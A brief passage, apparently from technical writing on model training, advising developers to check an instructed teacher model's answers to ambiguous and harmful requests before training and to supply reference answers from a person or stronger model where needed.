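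Developers can check the instructed model before training by sampling its answers to ambiguous requests as well as plainly harmful ones. Where it still answers badly, the student will need a reference answer from a person or a more capable model.
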